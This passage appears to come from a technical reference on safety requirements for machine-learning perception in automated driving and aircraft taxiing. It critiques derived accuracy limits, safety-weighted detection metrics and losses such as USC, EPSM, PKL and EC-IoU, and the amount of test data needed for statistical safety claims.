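Shahbeigi and colleagues finally require an accuracy of 0.889, which is lower than the 0.973 they derived. It lets the network be wrong in 11.1% of cases instead of 2.7%, about four times as often. They explain that they balanced the derived figure against other safeguards in the system and the results of offline validation. Both can be good reasons; for example, a tracker that bridges short gaps does make some errors harmless. But they do not name the safeguards or calculate how much each one contributes. Without that calculation, an assessor cannot tell whether the target was relaxed because the system can absorb more errors or because the network could not do better. An accuracy of 0.889 would comfortably meet the requirement from the capped version of the formula, but that version rests on the same unmeasured growth rate.

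### Why average accuracy cannot limit a run

All four of the developer's final requirements are averages, so they omit the limit of 143 consecutive frames, which was the point of the position requirement.

A simple model shows what is lost. Suppose that once the network is wrong, it has a fixed chance of being wrong again on the next frame, so that errors last L frames on average. If e is the share of wrong frames and the camera takes 360,000 images an hour, the expected number of errors per hour that last more than 143 frames is

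$$360{,}000 \times \frac{e}{L} \times \left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{143}$$

The limit for perception is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one such error in about 213 million hours.

| Average length of an error | Overlong errors per hour at accuracy 0.889 | Overlong errors per hour at accuracy 0.973 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames (1.6 metres of road) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 frames (3.1 metres) | 0.0011 | 0.00028 |
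| 20 frames (6.2 metres) | 1.3 | 0.32 |
| 50 frames (15.5 metres) | 44 | 11 |

Raising the accuracy from 0.889 to 0.973 makes overlong errors four times rarer, while halving the average error length from ten frames to five makes them about ten million times rarer. At 100 frames a second, the car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so a few metres of worn paint could easily cause errors in 20 frames in a row. With errors of that length, a network with either accuracy would exceed the limit at least once every few hours.

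The model is crude because it counts every wrong frame as a position error above 0.66 metres, which is too pessimistic, and ignores long stretches of bad road, which would produce more long runs of errors than a fixed chance of error would. Neither simplification changes the practical conclusion that developers should record the length of every run of errors on real sequences, and that the network's requirements should include a limit on runs as well as an average. SMIRK's limit on misses in five consecutive images is a small example of such a requirement.

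The limit should also state a duration, because how long a given number of frames lasts depends on the frame rate. The camera in Gauerhof and colleagues' pedestrian study takes 30 images a second. At that rate, 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds, and the car would travel 148 metres in that time.

### Misses, false alarms and position errors

Accuracy also treats a missed lane marking and a false one as the same mistake. Either can shift the estimated centre of the lane, but the danger differs. Shahbeigi and colleagues regard three kinds of error as the most critical: missing a real marking, reporting one where none exists, and reporting one as closer to the car than it is. Reporting one as farther away is less serious. They therefore set separate component requirements for missed and false markings. To exclude debris and scraps of worn paint, they use a length threshold of 30 centimetres,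 which they give as the minimum for a standard broken-line marking.

Another requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames in which the network reports no marking, to match the 0.94 seconds for which the tracker may extrapolate. The count includes true negatives, frames in which the network correctly finds no marking. A developer who looked only at the network's errors would miss these frames, even though they also leave the tracker with nothing to follow.

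Shahbeigi and colleagues turn the limit of 94 frames into a maximum share of undetected frames, 0.798. They take the 94th root of 6 in 10 billion, which treats the frames as independent. For the same network's accuracy bound, however, they assume that each failure makes the next more likely. If they had also applied the 5% growth to the share of undetected frames, the published method would have given about 0.08 instead of 0.798. People can notice such a conflict only if the developer writes down the assumption behind each number.

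They then combine the two bounds, 0.798 and 0.027, to get the limits on recall and precision. A network that meets both limits always has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the separate accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant. However, meeting both limits does not guarantee an error share of at most 0.027. If every frame contained a marking, a network that only just met them would be wrong in 9.4% of frames. Its error share would fall to 2.7% only if true negatives made up at least 71% of all frames. The strength of these two requirements therefore depends on how often the road has no marking to find, and a developer would have to record that share and check it on the roads where the car will drive.

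The position requirement has a different flaw, which is that its units are wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues use mean squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight, and they limit it to 0.66 metres, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, the square root of 0.66. A network that placed the lane 0.8 metres to one side in every frame would meet the requirement, with a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres. If the tracker passed this error on, the car would exceed its 0.66-metre limit for the whole journey.

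Lowering the limit to 0.44, the square of 0.66, would correct the units but would not enforce a maximum error. A network with no error in 90% of frames and an error of 2 metres in the other 10% has a mean squared error of 0.4, which is within the limit. To enforce the original requirement, a tester has to check the error in each frame against 0.66 metres and measure how long it stays above that value.

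### Splitting the operating conditions

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive these numbers for a single set of conditions and then extend them to the rest of the ODD. They describe the ODD as a tree whose main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. A partial operational domain (POD) is a part of the tree that describes one kind of situation, such as a particular road in sunshine. The developer starts with one POD and adds others that differ from it in at least one attribute, such as rain instead of sun, until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that could affect the network. Attributes that should not matter, such as air temperature, stay in the tree with a label so a reviewer can see that somebody considered them. Each performance requirement then includes a list of the PODs in which it must hold.

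The split helps only if the network has to pass in each POD separately. If 90% of driving is in sunshine, a network with an accuracy of 0.95 in sunshine and only 0.40 in rain still meets the overall requirement of 0.889.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes AMLAS, sets out conditions differently. For a stop sign detector, it lists six features, including rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations before impossible ones are removed. Hawkins uses the same list and asks for training and test data on every viable combination. A tree of PODs is easier to manage because developers can leave out branches that do not matter. However, it also makes combinations easier to overlook, since a tree that covers dry nights and wet days may not cover wet nights. For testing, Hawkins has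 the team add images of combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Shahbeigi and colleagues present PODs as a departure from AMLAS, which suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. The two approaches differ less in practice than this suggests, because the robustness requirement in the stop sign example is that the performance requirement must hold across all the listed conditions.

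### How AMLAS would test the requirements

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one score. They write that a system can meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways, and that a classifier usually has to trade off misses against false alarms. They also require the safety case to justify how the system's requirements were translated into requirements for the network.

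The stop sign example shows how hard this advice is to follow. To the 95% detection requirement described earlier, Paterson and colleagues add that the detector must report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. They then replace all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, because each missed sign counts as zero. It therefore meets the combined requirement but fails the 95% detection requirement. Paterson and colleagues ask the developer to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements. That would be impossible for this detector, so the developer would have to raise the threshold or, more simply, test the three requirements separately.

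Hawkins and colleagues also tell developers to state every assumption, either in the description of the operating environment or as a further requirement. For the lane-centring network, these assumptions would include the speed of 31 metres per second, the frame rate, the 5% growth, the tracker's ability to extrapolate for 0.94 seconds, and the correctness of the test labels. On labels, Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three eye specialists first labelled images by majority vote and later by discussing them until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the second set of labels.

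AMLAS offers two main ways to check whether the finished requirements are the right ones. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them. Simulation would suit the lane-centring example well. A few lines of code can stand in for the neural network, placing every marking 0.8 metres too far to the left, or failing for 20 frames at a time while keeping the average accuracy at 0.889. If the simulated car leaves its lane while the detector meets every limit, the requirements are wrong, and the team can find this out before training a network.

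## Weighting errors by their consequences in testing and training

Limits on average error and on runs of errors treat errors of the same size alike, even though one may cause a crash and another may do no harm. A safety-oriented metric gives more weight to more dangerous errors. Developers can use such a metric to compare finished detectors, or build it into training so that the network learns to avoid the most dangerous errors first.

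### Two boxes with the same overlap

Suppose the rear of an 8-metre-long truck is 20 metres ahead of a car. Two detectors each draw a box of the right size, but one puts the truck's rear at 18 metres and the other puts it at 22 metres. Each box overlaps 6 metres of the truck's length, and the box and truck together cover 10 metres, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6 in both cases. The position error is also the same, 2 metres.

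The car is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes at a constant rate to stop 1 metre behind the truck's reported rear. With the first box, it stops 3 metres short of the truck. With the second, it hits the truck at about 12 km/h, unless the detector corrects the error as the car approaches. The first error makes the car brake harder than it needs to, but it does not cause a collision.

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of metric that account for such consequences. Geometric metrics check where a box lies as seen from the car. Collision-based metrics estimate the crash that a missed object could cause. Planner-centric metrics measure how much an error changes the car's planned path.

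### Does the box cover the object?

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, proposed a geometric metric called uncompromising spatial constraints. It expresses the requirement that a predicted box cover the whole object as seen from the car and not place it farther away than it is. The metric takes the true box, the predicted box and the car's position, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The score has two factors. The first uses the camera's view, in which P is the predicted box and G the true one. It is the share of the true box that the predicted box covers:

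$$\mathrm{IoGT} = \frac{\mathrm{Area}(P \cap G)}{\mathrm{Area}(G)}$$

A large box too far away could still cover the object in this view, so the second factor compares distances in a view from above. It uses three points on each box: the closest to the car, and the leftmost and rightmost corners as seen from it. If g is the distance to a point on the true box and p the distance to the matching point on the predicted box, the average distance ratio is

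$$\mathrm{ADR} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \min\!\left(1, \frac{g_i}{p_i}\right)\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \mathrm{USC} = \mathrm{IoGT} \times \mathrm{ADR}$$

The truck box at 18 metres covers the truck completely and no part of it is too far away, so its USC is 1. The box at 22 metres appears smaller in the camera image and covers only 83% of the truck there. Its distance ratio is 0.91, which gives a USC of 0.75.

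The later paper *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) prints a maximum in place of the minimum. The distance ratio would then be 1 for the box that is too far away and 1.11 for the one that is too close, which contradicts the paper's explanation that the ratio never exceeds 1. The 2022 paper gives a formula equivalent to the one above, and anyone who implements the metric should use that version.

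USC scores only boxes that match a real object, so it says nothing about missed objects or false alarms. Liao and colleagues therefore average it over all kinds of object and combine the result, mAUSC, with an existing score:

$$\mathrm{NDS\text{-}USC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{NDS} + \mathrm{mAUSC})$$

NDS is the detection score of nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Half of the score is mean average precision (mAP), and the other half measures errors in the position, size, direction, speed and attributes of the objects found.

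A single number like this hides trade-offs. Misses and false alarms affect NDS-USC only through mAP, which makes up a quarter of the total. A detector could lose 20 points of mAP by missing more pedestrians and fully offset the loss by raising USC by 10 points on the objects it still finds. USC also doesn't penalise a box for being too large. If the truck's box had the right centre but were twice as long and twice as wide, USC would still be 1, although the box would extend into the neighbouring lanes and the car might brake for a truck it was safely passing. NDS penalises the wrong size, but size makes up only a twentieth of the combined score.

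In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues scored nine detectors on nuScenes: four that use cameras, four that use lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and one that uses both. Camera detectors trail far behind lidar detectors on ordinary position measures, but the gap was much smaller on mAUSC because many of the camera detectors' errors place objects too close or make them too large. PGD and BEVFusion did well on the usual scores but were weaker on mAUSC. The 2022 study had found a similar reversal within 10 metres, where PGD beat an older camera detector, FCOS3D, on both mAP and NDS but had a lower mAUSC.

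These comparisons measure safety only by the metric itself. They show that the choice of metric can change which detector looks best, but they did not test how a car would drive using the detectors' output. In a separate car-park simulation, Liao and colleagues found that NDS-USC tracked the collision rate more closely than NDS did.

### What would a missed object cost?

Besides slightly misplacing an object's box, a detector can miss the object entirely, and the danger then depends on what the object is and how soon the car could hit it. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives every object two scores between 0 and 1, criticality and severity. Criticality is how urgently the car needs to detect the object. For a vehicle on a collision course, it is almost 1 when one second remains before impact, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and almost 0 at four. A pedestrian within five or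 six metres always counts as fully critical, because people on foot can change direction instantly. Severity is how badly a collision would hurt someone, estimated from crash statistics.

The weight w of a missed object is its criticality c times its severity, and a detected object has a weight of 0. The object score is

$$S_{obj} = 1 - \frac{16\,w_0 + 4\,w_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i}{16\,c_0 + 4\,c_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} c_i}$$

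The misses are ranked from worst to least harmful. The worst counts 16 times and the second worst four times. The paper describes the order as increasing, but that would give the largest factor to the least harmful object. Suppose a car finds nine objects, each with a criticality of 0.1, and misses a tenth, a vehicle with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. Recall is 90%, but the score is only 0.16. Without the factors of 16 and 4, it would be 0.53.

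EPSM combines this score with one for lane detection, again weighting the worse one more heavily, and then adjusts the result for how the two interact. For example, a missed car in the next lane matters less if the system has located its own lane precisely. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into five bands, from "insufficient" to "very good". The underlying requirement is roughly that the system must detect anything it could soon hit, especially anything it could kill.

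The object part of the score has no term for false alarms, so it does not penalize ghost braking. It also uses an ordinary overlap threshold, 0.7 for vehicles, so both truck boxes above would count as equally bad misses.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 crash scenarios, using simulated sensors with adjustable errors instead of real detectors. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for objects, while the mean object safety score was 0.70. In one scenario, the car failed to detect a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This confirms that the formula responds to the errors it was designed to catch. Gamerdinger and colleagues did not test whether a higher EPSM score leads to fewer crashes.

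EPSM builds on a metric that the same group at the University of Tübingen first presented at a conference in 2020. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes this earlier metric. The metric starts from standard scores for detecting and tracking objects, then lowers them if the system takes too long to notice an object or outlines a nearby one inaccurately. For each missed object that will come closer than a safe distance, it estimates the speed of a collision, then multiplies the score by a factor for the worst one. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In one scene, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false alarms, so its precision is 100%, but one of the missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path, so the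 safety score is 0.

These factors are value judgements. Volk and colleagues chose 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps, so the deduction for a probable death is only twice that for a serious injury. The labels for the score bands are also judgements. In the older metric, a score between 0.4 and 0.6 is "good, low probability of minor injuries". In EPSM, the same band has the same description of injuries but is labelled "bad".

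Weights based on injury statistics still involve a value judgment. EPSM's severity model includes a pedestrian's age, because older people are more likely to die when a car hits them. At 50 km/h, its formulas give a severity of 0.74 for failing to detect an 80-year-old and 0.60 for failing to detect a 30-year-old. Even if the injury model is accurate, it doesn't determine whether a manufacturer should accept more missed detections of younger people in exchange for fewer of older people. A developer who uses such weights should record them in the safety case as decisions, with reasons, so that an assessor can challenge them.

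The assessor also needs the plain error counts next to the score. On a virtual country road with only two objects, the RRC detector had a recall of 14% and a safety score of 0.79, which counts as "very good". Volk and colleagues explain that one object was far away and irrelevant to safety. That may be right, but it depends entirely on how the metric calculates a safe distance.

### Would the car drive differently?

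Instead of choosing weights by hand, developers can let a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, determine which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, the planner gives a probability for every place where the car might be over the next four seconds. Their metric, PKL, adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

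$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\big\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here x is the car's position, Δ is the time ahead, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. PKL is 0 for a perfect detector and has no upper limit. It expresses the requirement that detection errors not change what the car would do.

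A planner that chooses only between braking and driving on might give braking a probability of 90% when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and the probability drops to 20%, the divergence is 1.15. If the detector misses a parked car behind and the probability drops only to 88%, the divergence is 0.002. The divergence gives more weight to missing the pedestrian without anyone having to specify that the pedestrian matters more.

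The measure depends on how much the plan changes, not on whether the change is dangerous. If the road is clear and a false alarm raises the probability of braking from 10% to 80%, the divergence is again 1.15. Needless braking and a failure to brake for a pedestrian therefore get the same score, although they may need very different limits.

Philion and colleagues trained their planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. They showed people scenes in which PKL and the standard metrics disagreed about which detections were worse, and people sided with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition about driving, but the comparison did not measure crashes. PKL also assumes that other road users do not react during the four seconds.

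The score's reliability depends on the planner's. The position that Philion and colleagues' planner rated most probable was, on average, 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this kind, warns that the same detector can get different scores with different planners, and recommends verifying the planner first and comparing only scores from the same planner. A developer's limit on PKL therefore stops being valid when the planning software changes.

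### Training a detector to get the near side right

During training, a program adjusts the network to reduce its loss, the penalty for its answers, so developers can make dangerous errors rarer by giving them larger penalties. USC is poorly suited to this on its own, because it gives no reason to improve a box once the box covers the object. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a graded alternative, ego-centric intersection over union. It gives each point of the true object a weight that depends on its distance ρ from the car:

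$$\omega(x,y) = \left(\frac{\rho_{\text{centre}}}{\rho(x,y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The centre of the object has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points less. The number α sets how strong the effect is. If W is the area of a region with these weights included, then

$$\mathrm{EC\text{-}IoU} = \frac{W(P \cap G)}{W(G) + \mathrm{Area}(P) - \mathrm{Area}(P \cap G)}$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary IoU. With α = 4, the rear of the truck, 20 metres away, has a weight of (24/20)⁴ = 2.07, and the front, at 28 metres, 0.54. The truck's weighted area per metre of width is 8.79. The box at 18 metres covers 7.53 of it and the box at 22 metres covers 5.35. Each box also covers 2 metres of empty road, which brings the denominator to 10.79. The first box scores 7.53/10.79 = 0.70 and the second 5.35/10.79 = 0.50.

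| Metric | Box at 18 metres | Box at 22 metres |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| USC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The loss is 1 minus EC-IoU, so with α = 4 the more dangerous box gets a penalty of 0.50 and the other 0.30. Only a perfect box has an EC-IoU of 1, so the network cannot reach the lowest penalty by placing every box too close.

In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues also used EC-IoU for testing, to score a system that combines a car's sensors with sensors mounted beside an intersection near Munich. With ordinary IoU, adding the roadside sensors raised the mean average precision of the lidar version from 57.0% to 67.5%. With EC-IoU, it rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

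Liao and colleagues then tried to estimate how many crashes the roadside sensors would prevent. For the version with both cameras and lidar, they used a 7.5-point gain in the score to forecast that collisions at an intersection would fall from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The calculation assumes a correlation of −0.8 between the score and collisions. It also takes the spread in collisions from the variation that chance alone would produce in yearly counts, which a better detector does not remove. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, and the forecast should not be used as evidence in a safety case.

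### What the new losses achieved

The first training results, in the 2024 paper, were mixed. Liao and colleagues continued training PGD, the camera detector, on KITTI, another collection of recorded drives, and reported the best of ten runs. With ordinary IoU as the loss, mean average precision measured using EC-IoU rose from 7.2% to 9.4%. With EC-IoU as the loss, it rose to 10.1%. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from training on overlap rather than from the safety weighting. For pedestrians, the score fell from 5.6% to 5.3%, and Liao and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few pedestrians, especially close ones.

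The 2022 paper had tried a loss based on the coverage part of USC. The loss raised PGD's mAUSC on nuScenes from 75.4% to 78.5%, averaged over five runs, but hardly changed NDS. The scores for pedestrians, cars and trucks rose by at most 0.4 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from other object classes.

In 2026, Liao and colleagues repeated the EC-IoU experiment on nuScenes, running each setting three times. With α = 4, NDS-USC rose from 64.2% to 65.4% for PGD and from 64.1% to 64.8% for PETR, a newer camera detector. The ordinary scores rose slightly too.

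Once developers have trained a network on a metric, that metric is no longer an independent test of the network, because the network may have learned to raise the score without becoming safer. This can easily happen with USC. Suppose a detector places half of all trucks half a metre too far away and the rest half a metre too close. At 20 metres, its average USC is 0.96. Subtracting half a metre from every distance raises the average to 1.00, but the average position error is still half a metre. This gain of 3.6 points is larger than the 3.2 points from the special loss.

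Testing a detector trained on EC-IoU with USC gives only a partial answer, because both measures reward boxes that are closer to the car. The rise in the ordinary scores is better evidence, since pulling every box closer is unlikely to improve mAP. A measure of what the car does would be stronger evidence than either.

Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to the detection part of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. They left everything else unchanged and averaged the results over ten training runs.

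| Measure | Standard loss | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate of planned paths | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| EC-IoU | 42.5% | 43.2% | 43.3% |
| IoU | 44.0% | 43.7% | 43.5% |
| NDS | 52.4% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 29.7% with α = 4, although two of the ordinary detection scores worsened slightly. A developer who chose the network by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions.

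The test counts collisions by comparing the planned path with a recorded drive, in which neither the car nor anyone else reacts to the plan, so these are not real or simulated crashes. The number of collisions is also small. nuScenes contains about 40,000 labelled moments, and even if the test used all of them instead of only a part, a drop from 0.111% to 0.078% would mean about 13 fewer colliding plans. Ten training runs make it less likely that the improvement came from chance in training, but all ten were tested on the same few dangerous moments. The result justifies a closed-loop test, in which the car acts on its plans, but is too weak to support a claim about crashes on the road.

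### Larger penalties for missing pedestrians at risk

EC-IoU improves the boxes of objects that a detector finds. To reduce the number of people it misses, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, changed the penalty for failing to recognise a pedestrian. They first give every pedestrian in the training data a criticality κ between 0 and 1. Two thirds of it depend on the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could collide if the pedestrian moved in the worst possible way, and one third depends on distance. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the loss is

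$$L = -0.25\,(1-p)^{\,2-\kappa}\,\log p$$

With κ = 0, this is the focal loss, a standard formula that gives less weight to examples the network already handles well. A higher κ weakens that effect. At p = 0.6, the penalty is 0.020 for a distant pedestrian (κ = 0) and 0.051 for one in immediate danger (κ = 1).

The formula has the odd side effect of raising the penalty by the largest factor for pedestrians the network already recognises. At p = 0.9, the penalty for a critical pedestrian is ten times that for an uncritical one. At p = 0.1, where the network is close to missing the person, it is only 11% higher. A simple multiplier, such as 1 + κ, would raise the penalty by the same factor in both cases.

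Lyssenko and colleagues measured safety as recall among critical pedestrians, meaning those within 20 metres whom the car could hit in less than 1.7 seconds. The nuScenes validation data contained 159 such pedestrians.

| Detector | Recall with the standard loss | Recall with the new loss | More critical pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 88.1% | 90.6% | 4 |
| FCOS | 91.8% | 95.0% | 5 |

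Raising the penalty equally for all pedestrians worked less well. It gave RetinaNet a recall of 89.9% and lowered FCOS's to 83.0%. With the new loss, the overall precision of both detectors changed by less than one point. These results are encouraging, but four or five people are too few to establish the size of the benefit. FCOS found just as many critical pedestrians when criticality was based on distance alone, so the more elaborate calculation of collision times may be unnecessary.

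The method does not address false alarms, a gap that Lyssenko and colleagues acknowledge. FCOS had a precision of only 32%, and a car that acted on every detection would brake constantly. A requirement on critical misses therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, which SMIRK's requirements included.

### Turning driving rules into rewards

All of these losses judge the detector's output. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, judge what the car does with it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. Here, the action is a set of detections. A controller accelerates or brakes in response, the driving simulator CARLA moves the scene forward by a tenth of a second, and four rules measure what went wrong:

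| Rule | Size of a violation |
|---|---|
| Do not collide | The square of the car's speed at the collision |
| Keep a safe distance | The number of metres by which the car is too close |
| Do not brake without need | The strength of the braking |
| Keep moving when the road is clear | The shortfall in acceleration |

If a wrong detection leads to a violation, the training program replaces it with the correct one and rewards the network for giving that answer. The reward grows with the violations from that moment to the end of the drive, so the network learns most from the errors that had the worst consequences. The method needs no formula for how detections affect driving, so it works with any controller. It assumes that the controller would break no rules with perfect perception. If that is false, training attributes the controller's mistakes to the network.

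The rules come from a framework called a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance so that no amount of smooth driving can make up for a collision. Fan and colleagues leave out the ranking and add the four violations together, which allows the trade-offs that a ranking would rule out. A collision at 5 metres per second adds 25 points for each time step. Driving 4 metres too close for seven time steps adds 28, so it counts as slightly worse than one time step of that collision. The choice of units also weights the rules implicitly, since measuring speed in kilometres per hour would make collisions count 13 times as much.

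Fan and colleagues compared three versions of the same detector: one trained for correct detections, one trained only on the rules and one trained on both. They tested each version on a new map, in clear weather and in fog. None of this training included fog.

| Violations | Trained on detections | Trained on rules | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, clear weather | 42.8 | 25.1 | 45.7 |
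| All rules, clear weather | 105.6 | 76.5 | 102.3 |
| Collisions, fog | 303.6 | 47.4 | 86.1 |
| All rules, fog | 479.3 | 129.4 | 164.0 |

The test is closed-loop, so the car's own behaviour in the simulator causes the collisions, which makes them stronger evidence than a higher detection score. In fog, both versions trained on the rules did far better than the one trained on detections alone. In clear weather, the version trained on both rules and detections had slightly more severe collisions than the one trained on detections alone, which the sum over all rules doesn't show. The test also uses the same four rules as the training, so it can't reveal a danger that the rules leave out.

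In clear weather, the version trained only on the rules recognised 84% of the objects that the rules cover, compared with 54% for the version trained on detections. It was less accurate on all other objects, at 58% compared with 66%. This could be dangerous because the rules cover only objects ahead in the car's own lane, so training on them alone does little to teach a network to detect a car in the next lane that is about to cut in.

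## How much test data a safety claim needs

When trained with the loss for critical pedestrians described above, RetinaNet found 144 of the 159 people at risk, a recall of 90.6%. If those 159 people are a random sample, the detector's true recall could plausibly be from about 85% to 95%. Developers have to show how far a score could be from the true value before they can use it as evidence that a detector meets a requirement. That depends on how many independent cases the test contains and how rare the failures have to be. The calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is named.

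### The miss rate on single images

The aircraft sign detector may miss a No Entry sign in at most 10% of test images, while the safety calculation behind that limit tolerates 12.4% if misses are independent. To find out how many images a developer needs to measure the rate within this gap, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. It limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to be from its true value. If R is the true miss rate, R̂ the measured one and ε the tolerance, then

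$$\Pr(|R-\hat{R}|>\varepsilon)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a misleading result, and solving for n gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai chooses a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and a δ of 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithm of 2/δ is 7.60 and 2ε² is 0.000288, so the test needs 26,393 independent images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images.

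Pai picked δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, which limits how often the component fails. But δ limits how often a test gives a misleading answer, so an assessor could reasonably ask for another value.

Pai acknowledges that the result is also pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the miss rate, so it has to cover a miss rate of 50%, where the measured rate varies most between tests. With the binomial distribution and a miss rate near 10%, the same tolerance and δ require only about 6,800 images.

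Developers can need even less test data if they test the claim itself. An exact binomial test calculates the probability of getting a given number of misses or fewer if the true miss rate were 12.4%. For 176 misses in 1,760 images, that probability is just under 1 in 1,000. But a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would fail a test with this limit about half the time. With 3,400 images and a limit of 362 misses, it would pass nine times out of ten.

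### Tests without a failure

A good miss rate on single images does not show that the component meets its objective, which is to leave fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs unconfirmed. The simplest direct test is to count encounters with signs and see whether the component ever fails. If its failure rate is p, it gets through n independent encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% statistical confidence, a component at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

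$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Statistical confidence describes the test and is unrelated to a model's confidence score. For small p, the number of test cases needed is close to 3 divided by p.

| Requirement | Highest permitted failure rate | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sign detector, single image | 1 in 10 | 29 images |
| Sign detector, whole encounter | 2 in 10,000 | 14,978 encounters |
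| Lane-centring perception | 4.7 in a billion per hour | About 640 million hours |

At two signs per flight, 14,978 encounters would take about 7,500 flights, which is expensive but possible. The lane-centring target cannot be reached before a product goes on sale, because a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 73 years. If the developer retrained the network during that time, the count would restart unless someone could show that the old hours still applied to the new version.

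Good components often fail a test that allows no failures. If the sign component missed 10% of images independently, its failure rate would be a quarter of the limit, yet it would have only a 47% chance of completing 14,978 encounters without a failure. A developer can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure in about 23,700 encounters or two in about 31,500. The developer has to choose the length in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the component passes gives a bad component more than a 5% chance of passing.

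### What counts as one sample

These numbers are all based on the assumption that samples are independent, but images from a video are not. Replaying a recording adds no evidence, because the network would only produce the same outputs again.

Correlated images still carry some information. If the errors on m images of one approach have a correlation of ρ, the images tell a tester as much about the average miss rate as this many independent ones:

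$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With the illustrative correlation of 0.2 used earlier, 12 images from one approach are worth 3.75 independent ones. Pai's 26,393 independent images would then require about 7,040 approaches, compared with 2,200 if all 12 images were independent. A faster camera would hardly help, because no number of images from one approach is worth more than five independent ones.

For the objective itself, each approach counts once, but even whole approaches can be related. An aircraft that passes the same 30 signs 500 times has 15,000 encounters, but these provide little evidence about signs at other airports. Before counting, the developer therefore has to identify what could make several failures happen together, such as a worn sign, an airport's lighting or a day of low sun, and collect enough different examples of each.

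Burton wants test inputs that represent the conditions of use and can also expose failures, for instance by including edge cases. Doing both with one dataset is hard. A test full of difficult images overstates the failure rate in service, unless the developer weights each image by how often such conditions occur. A random sample avoids this problem but contains few difficult cases.

If low sun occurs in 5% of encounters, a random sample of 14,978 encounters contains about 750 with low sun. If the component handles all of these, the developer has shown only that its failure rate in low sun is below 0.4%, which is 20 times the objective. Whether this is enough depends on how the requirement is worded. Pai's objective is an average over all taxi operations, so one count is enough if the sample has the right mix of conditions. Requirements that must hold in every set of conditions, like those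 of Shahbeigi and colleagues, need a separate count for each set.

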